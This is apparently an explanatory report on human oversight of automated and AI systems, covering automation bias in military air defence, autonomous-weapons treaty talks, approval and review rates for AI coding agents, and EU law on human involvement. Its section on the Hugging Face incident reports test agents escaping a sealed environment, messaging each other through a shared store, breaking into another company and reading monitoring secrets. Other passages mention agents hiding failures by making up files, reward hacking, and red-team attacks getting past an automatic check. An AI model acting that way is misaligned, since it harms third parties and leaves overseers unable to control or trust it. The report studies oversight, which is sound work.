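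Like an override rate, the curve doesn't show whether people were right to follow the advice. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to anyone who might know more. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the right-hand end of the quiz curve is based on very few people.

There is some evidence that knowing more about AI helped people use its advice accurately. Among those who had done badly in practice, accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70% with more background in AI. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

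Information about the AI's testing made a clear difference to people who already trusted AI more than average, but much less of a difference to those who trusted it less. An army that publishes good test results may therefore persuade mainly the operators who were already inclined to defer to the AI.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI.

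Cadets also responded more sensibly than the young civilians to what they heard about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it was well tested as when told it was still being tested, and whether it was a human or an AI made little difference. Neither factor clearly affected the civilians.

Kahn and colleagues credit military education but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were more common. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the test, and those who did earned a small bonus in their course. None had to make decisions under an apparent missile attack.

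The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a lot of algorithm aversion. This figure is probably inflated. They counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it. They say they included only advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of trials suggests otherwise. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, whether or not it agreed with the cadet's first answer. The analysis covers 516. If it included advice that agreed with the first answer, a cadet who was already right would count as having rejected correct advice.

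The test also could not detect the error that Skitka's students made most clearly, which was missing an event because the aid did not prompt them. An air defence operator can make the same error by missing a real missile that the software has not flagged.

### How much human judgement the rules require

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Kahn and colleagues still cited in May 2026, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must generally approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

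The word "appropriate" lets the standard vary with the weapon and the situation, which makes sense because a missile interceptor is very different from a drone that hunts people. But it also makes the standard hard to enforce. Hawley says that Patriot operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials often considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the control station. Having someone there would not by itself satisfy tracking or tracing, the two conditions for meaningful human control.

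The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that, according to Anews, would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. The argument for a treaty is partly legal. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, which is difficult if they don't know what the weapon will hit.

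Opponents answer that these laws already apply to autonomous weapons, so new ones may be unnecessary. Another objection is that approving each shot is unworkable at the speed of modern war. Hawley is not enthusiastic about automation, but he accepts this objection for an attack by many ballistic missiles at once. Operators who insisted on checking every target could be overwhelmed, and he also considers too much distrust of the system a failure.

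After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each shot. Hawley says getting approval often takes too long against a ballistic missile, and that the change effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The objection is convincing for incoming missiles but much weaker for other targets. Even the Tornado's case is doubtful, since the missile crew had a minute and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. People usually have more than 20 seconds to decide whether to attack a suspected militant on a list. An army that reviews each name slowly will attack fewer people, which may be a military disadvantage, but no physical limit stops it from choosing that pace.

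The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. The ICRC's proposal would restrict weapons that target objects such as missiles but would not ban them all, so a treaty could still allow Patriot. A treaty could also fail to cover Lavender and Maven. If it applied only to weapons that select and attack targets without human approval, a system would be exempt as long as an officer approved each strike, even after only a few seconds.

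Governments have found it easier to agree on training. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration, which says that personnel should understand military AI well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the expert group in Geneva also called for measures to detect and correct it. Kahn and colleagues warn that training operators will not help if their superiors set procedures that require them to trust a system more than it deserves. The Patriot crews were following such procedures.

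### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference on 16–20 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

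Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called on the conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, while Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty.

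Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity and warned that the risks had grown during 2026. Campaigners complained that governments had shut observers out of many discussions.

If the experts fail to agree in 2028, supporters could take the negotiations to the General Assembly, as Stop Killer Robots has suggested. No single country could veto a treaty there, but it would bind only the countries that joined it, and those with the most advanced weapons could stay out.

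## AI agents: approving, interrupting and finding out late

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps using software tools, with little or no instruction between steps. If a user asks it to fix a fault on a website, it might search the files, rewrite some code, run tests, install a missing program and publish the result. A programmer using an agent may have to judge hundreds of these small actions in a day, whereas an officer reviewing a list of targets judges one name at a time.

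The user can approve each action an agent takes (staying "in the loop") or step in only if something looks wrong (staying "on the loop"). Most evidence on how people choose between the two comes from programming, where agents first became popular.

### Why many steps are harder to judge than one

Someone supervising an AI agent has to follow its plan, tool choices, results and sometimes its exchanges with other agents, which can appear faster than anyone can read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the task finished but is expected to foresee how it could go wrong.

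Small risks add up over a long task. If each step independently has a 1 in 500 chance of doing harm, a 200-step task has about a one in three chance of including at least one harmful step. In practice the steps aren't independent, because an early mistake can lead the agent into later ones.

Reading the agent's own summary is quicker but not very safe. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up files. They also cite a 2026 study of experienced developers, who tended to assume that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

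Some people supervise several agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who usually runs three or four sessions and checks on them when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but while he reads one agent's work, nobody is watching the others.

### Approving almost everything

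Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

An override rate of 3% is consistent with careful review, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. They may look harder at plans because plans come up less often and are easier to understand than commands. They may also reject plans because they want something different, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

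Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people for what they knew was a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers working on their own files. The decline within sessions looks like fatigue, although people who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Programmers working on their own files would still have to be several times more attentive than these testers to catch most dangerous commands.

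Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had set up rules that in effect let the agent run any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's approval rate therefore covers only the requests that users had not chosen to skip.

### Letting the agent run and interrupting it

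People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic argues that these users were still supervising the agent, but in a different way. People who approve every action have little reason to interrupt because they can refuse the next request, while those who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and stop it.

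This is plausible, so more automatic approval need not mean less attention. A user who automatically approves 100 routine requests and reads the code at the end may notice more than one who clicks through all 100. But the interruption figures are weak evidence of this. The Decoder, a technology news site, called the rise from 5% to 9% slight. If experienced users give the agent longer tasks, each turn offers more chances to interrupt, so the rate could rise without anyone watching more closely.

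Most interruptions seem to have been ordinary management of the work, though some corrections may have prevented harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons, and privacy rules prevented it from reading the conversations to check the results.

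The agent also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps a supervisor who can't watch everything, but only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds. In the longest 0.1%, the agent worked for over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months before. Anthropic also estimated that people had some involvement in 73% of individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. That share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. It estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

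These findings cover only one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the beginning.

### More code than people can review

Programmers have a second chance to catch an agent's mistakes during code review. A colleague normally reviews each pull request, a proposed change to the company's shared code, before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year.

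The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company had roughly reached its target for each developer, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
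| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. The number of changes without human review therefore rose about ninefold, even though people were reviewing more changes than before. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

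Reviewers coped mainly by approving pull requests without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without commenting. This is what one would expect from people with more to read and no more time, but it doesn't prove that they stopped checking, because a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say.

Human review fell because there was so much more code. Trust or distrust of AI doesn't seem to explain the drop. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments.

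The company had no obvious disaster as a result. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before or make an unusual number of bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but note that such measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its spending on these tools, so other companies may see smaller gains and less strain.

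Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use got a review from someone other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally instead of letting the most prolific dominate. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate was below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so some of the difference comes from the people themselves rather than their use of agents.

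Reviewers can also overlook the changes that most need review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

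In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer security. It ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the tests. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

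Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The account of Hugging Face's response comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages in a shared software store and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw examples around 26 May, but the tests and training went on |
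| 26–27 June | Took control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June; on-call staff investigated and decided the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Got onto the internet by a new route | OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it, without knowing whose agents they were |
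| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI investigated |

On 27 June, people could still have prevented everything that followed at Hugging Face. The monitoring tool had raised an alert, and the staff on call had correctly traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board. They had the authority to stop the test but chose not to. The alert was probably easier to dismiss because the test was meant to produce hacking.

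OpenAI had another chance to intervene on 5 July, and this time it did. But the people running the incident response didn't realise that the agents had been communicating, or why that mattered, although another team at the company had seen it happen in May. The responders fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests, and a day later the agents found another way out. The Lion Air crew who saved their aircraft had likewise reported only part of what they learned to the people who returned it to service.

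Nobody could undo the break-in after 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files their agents had collected and called to warn the company, which had already replaced two of them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, that was when OpenAI realised this was the same incident Hugging Face had announced.

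OpenAI stopped the tests that day, about nine days after the break-in began. It could still contain the damage to its own systems, where staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, but it was a week too late to protect Hugging Face.

This account relies heavily on OpenAI's own records. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left out the decision of 27 June and the slow discovery after 13 July, which matter most for judging the people in charge. OpenAI does admit in its report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

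Other companies besides OpenAI also lost track of their agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### Stopping the models

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could still shut the models down. By 23 July it had stopped all known work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and others derived from it. But on 29 July, staff found another version still running and shut that down too.

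OpenAI then paused work beyond the models involved, halting some aspects of its AI training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). In late August, Axios reported that OpenAI was still pausing some work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Such delays are expensive because AI companies race to release new models, but OpenAI has not said how much this one cost.

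The pauses are good evidence that a developer can still halt its own systems. They also show that halting a system is different from overriding single decisions, because a few people could switch off the machines the agents ran on even though nobody at OpenAI could have reviewed every step the agents took.

That power is useful only if someone uses it in time, and the agents' actions could have made this harder. Axios reports that the agents were able to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. There is no sign that they used these secrets to avoid being shut down, and OpenAI says they were trying to solve the tests. But a company that relies on monitoring has to prevent agents from gaining access to the monitoring tool.

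### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues see a more basic problem than slow reactions. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it.

They first argue that when an agent asks for approval again and again, and the answer is nearly always yes, its user begins to approve out of habit. That habit is hard to break when a request needs careful thought. The second step is deskilling, since a programmer who mostly approves an agent's code writes less of their own and knows the project less well. Newcomers may never learn the work well enough to judge it.

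The third step is more speculative. Developers often train models on human ratings and treat approvals as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could push an agent towards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users would then check even less, even if neither the agent nor its developers intended that.

Evidence for the first step is fairly good. The coding testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, and He and colleagues' reviewers approved more without comment as their workload grew. Evidence for the second step is weaker and includes users' own reports, a study of brain activity during essay writing, and the non-randomised Polish colonoscopy study. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and cite only indirect evidence for it, such as findings that people prefer models that flatter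 them. OpenAI's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, but those rewards came from automatic scoring, not tired people, so this is a different fault.

The proposed remedies cover both the software and the workplace. Some would give users fewer and better decisions to make. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. Or it could stop only before steps with serious consequences and offer a choice between alternatives. Users could also write down their own view before seeing the agent's, as some researchers recommend for doctors.

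Other remedies test the supervisor. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and give a break or more training to people who miss them. It could also track whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same. Planted errors would be much more informative than an override rate, because the employer knows which items are wrong. Such testing is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and managers could use the results to punish people. Employees who knew about the planted errors might learn to spot only those.

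The workplace remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and removing targets that reward volume. Another is that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. This rule would be hard to apply to ordinary users, because they want the result. It would be easier to apply in a company that already has separate reviewers, but the company in He and colleagues' paper was short of reviewers.

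Most of these ideas have some support from research on other kinds of machine, but nobody has tested them all together on agents. Users may not welcome them, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. They don't expect better explanations to solve the problem, because tired users don't read them and a persuasive explanation can increase misplaced trust. Both arguments are reasonable, though the first is partly a forecast.

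### Limits and automatic checks instead of approvals

Anthropic responded differently to its users' fatigue, making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

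Anthropic ran this check on the same dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 testers. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals give the full comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the tester to the check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The case for automatic checking is therefore strong when people click through requests. It is weaker for people who read carefully, because the experiment included few of them.

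Wrongly blocking an action is also less disruptive than a false alarm in a hospital. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. The refusal goes to the agent rather than the user, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. The user has to step in only if the agent can't make progress, for example after three refusals in a row. People therefore see few alarms, and the ones they see are more likely to deserve attention.

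In the earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the branches" may not mean to include the copies that colleagues share. Users who pay attention can still add something because they know what they meant, just as Allegheny's call screeners knew things about a family that the score left out. Anthropic accepts that the check is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes systems.

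Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, which makes its product more useful by letting the agent run for longer. It brought in an outside company, Apollo Research, to attack the check. Apollo's attacks got past it 12% of the time at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

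Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do without permission, and they don't defend endless requests for approval. They disagree with Anthropic about what is left for the person to do. If the check handles nearly everything, users will have had even less practice at answering when a question does reach them. Anthropic's tests measured whether the check stops bad actions today, so they can't show whether its users will still be able to judge the hard cases in two years.

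The Hugging Face break-in offers some support to each. The models ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products, and that review flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later tried it on records of the incident. Firm limits on the agents' internet access would have prevented the attack, however tired the people supervising them were. But OpenAI believed it had such limits, and although its monitoring tool sent an alert two weeks before the break-in, a person still had to take it seriously.

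A sensible system would block forbidden actions with fixed limits, check routine steps automatically, and have people review plans and any actions that are hard to reverse. Users already push back on plans far more than on single commands. They would still need a way to confirm that the agent kept to the plan, because developers tend to assume that it did.

Companies are moving in this direction before anyone knows how well it works outside programming. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. The safety figures it has published come from its coding agent, whose users can often read the commands they are asked to approve.

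## Laws that require a person who can override

The law often requires a human to take part when software helps decide who keeps a job or receives a benefit, whereas programmers can mostly choose how closely to check an AI agent. In the European Union, the main rules are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and Articles 14 and 26 of the newer AI Act.

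### What counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must still let them give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

The word "solely" could make the rule easy to avoid, because a company might have an employee approve whatever the software proposes. EU regulators have tried to prevent this with guidelines under which the person's involvement can't be just symbolic, and the person must have the authority and ability to change the decision (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

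Dutch courts applied this test after Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Software had flagged the drivers, but Uber said a specialist team then investigated and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021, the Amsterdam district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the four drivers won because Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions about them. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples of the team talking to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' side, quotes the court's finding that the reviews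 were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which persuaded the court that a human had really taken part.

The court therefore counted an interview as human involvement, but not the agreement of two employees. This makes some sense, because a driver may be able to explain a strange route or a cancelled trip with information that isn't in the software. But the court was deciding whether a person had taken part, not whether Uber was right about the fraud, and a company could interview every driver and still accept the software's conclusion every time.

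In linked cases against Uber and another ride company, Ola, the court also held that drivers could learn which factors went into an automated decision and how much each one counted. But it limited this right to fully automated decisions, so a company that adds a real reviewer may have to tell people less about its software. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that Austria's regulator adopted in 2020. The AI Act partly fills this gap with a right to an explanation of some decisions that people make with high-risk systems.

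In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case where it found no human involvement. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and had blocked drivers with low ratings temporarily or permanently. A French human rights group had filed the complaint on drivers' behalf in 2020, about six years before the fine.

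The Next Web reports in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* that only Meta has received a larger GDPR fine and that Uber will appeal. According to Hennis (2026) in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Uber says people now take part in suspension decisions and drivers can challenge them.

Article 22 is harder to apply to very frequent decisions. A document on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, sets out a collective claim that Uber also breaks Article 22 when it uses software to set drivers' pay and allocate rides. No court has accepted this claim yet. If one did, Uber would have to rely on an exception or change how it sets pay, because it could hardly have someone interview the driver before every trip.

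### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing, courts and public benefits. It exempts military systems, so it does not regulate weapons. Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

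- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

When a system recognises someone at a distance, for example by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

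Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Together, the two articles cover most of what an operator needs to override a machine. They don't mention time, though the duty to give support might include it. A reviewer could be well trained and have full authority to reject a recommendation, but still have only 20 seconds for each case.

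These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It will therefore be some time before a court decides how much training or support is enough. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody has said exactly how companies should comply or who the overseer should be.

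### Green's case against oversight rules

Some researchers think better drafting won't solve the problem. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" involvement.

Green argues that these laws all require something people can't reliably do. Agencies buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. He cites research from 2020 in which London police thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Explaining a tool's recommendations doesn't reliably help, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations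 more.

Green also argues that the rules make bad tools look safe. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

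Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is in effect automated. Hennis, who writes for a training company, similarly advises that reviewers should disagree with the software often enough to show that they can. Using the override rate as evidence of compliance might expose rubber-stamping, but it also gives organisations a reason to reject good recommendations. If a tool is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who overrides it in 5% of cases to satisfy an auditor will make the results worse.

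Green would have agencies prove that a tool works with its human users before they adopt it. An agency would first ask whether anyone should use such a tool at all, since he thinks governments should ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the tool is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
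|---|---|---|
| Tool is not trustworthy | Mainly or only people, unless tests show the tool helps | Only people |
| Tool is trustworthy | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people, unless tests show the tool helps |

The tests would start in a laboratory with members of the public, who are cheap and quick to recruit, and then move to the staff who would use the tool. The agency would publish the results and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. If the agency went ahead, it would keep monitoring how staff used the tool.

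Some later evidence is more encouraging than Green's account. He wrote that people typically override algorithms in harmful ways, but in Wisconsin's bail trial the judges imposed less unnecessary cash bail than the software would have. In the Colorado trial, children had fewer injuries when social workers could see a risk score. That trial also supports his remedy, since the county learned this only by withholding the score from some teams' cases. Judges in Virginia used their risk scores less over time, which is a good reason to keep monitoring.

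Green's proposal holds software to a stricter standard than people. An agency that can't afford a trial would keep making decisions without the tool, and nobody would have to prove that those decisions were good. Green replies that rejecting a tool doesn't mean changing nothing, because agencies can make other reforms. But some won't, and a good tool might then have been better than no reform.

### Who takes the blame

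People who can't do the checking that a law assigns to them may still take the blame when the checking fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 paper that a human operator who had little control over what happened can similarly absorb blame, protecting the machine and the company behind it.

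Green applies the idea to a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the technology, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they had chosen to use the system.

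The officers were partly to blame. At that error rate, a detective who assumed every match was false would nearly always have been right, so an arrest required much better evidence. But the error rate also makes it hard to defend a system that relied on detectives to remember this every time.

Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person, though. Bail judges and Spanish police officers may be less likely to be blamed if they follow the software. A law that makes reviewers more afraid of blame could therefore make them override the software less often, even when they are right to doubt it.

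The EU rules put much of the legal responsibility on organisations. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not its staff, and Hennis points out that a company can't hand its Article 22 duty to a software supplier by contract. An overseer whose employer gave them no training could also cite Article 26. None of this stops an employer from disciplining the overseer.

### The different jobs of a person in the loop

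A reviewer who catches few errors may still be useful, because catching errors may not be their only job. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguished several roles in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which Crick (2026) briefly summarises in *Human rights in the loop*. The table shows some of these roles, with an example of each.

| Role | What the person does | Example |
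|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches the machine's mistakes | A supervisor rejects a score raised by a father who has no contact with the child |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | A judge explains a sentence in court |
| Dignitary | Treats the person affected as an individual | A panel hears a claimant before refusing a benefit |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | A commander approves a strike |
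| Friction | Slows the process down | A programmer has to approve a command |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | An employee tells a driver how to challenge a suspension |

These roles can conflict. A reviewer who expects to take the blame may be worse at correcting errors, and one who has to explain every decision carefully will handle fewer cases. A law that only requires "human oversight" leaves the employer to choose which role to prioritize. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is mostly about correcting errors. The Amsterdam court gave more weight to whether someone had heard the driver's side.

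### Do people and AI do better together?

Experiments can test the idea that a person will correct the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted the results into a standard measure, Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

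*g* = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

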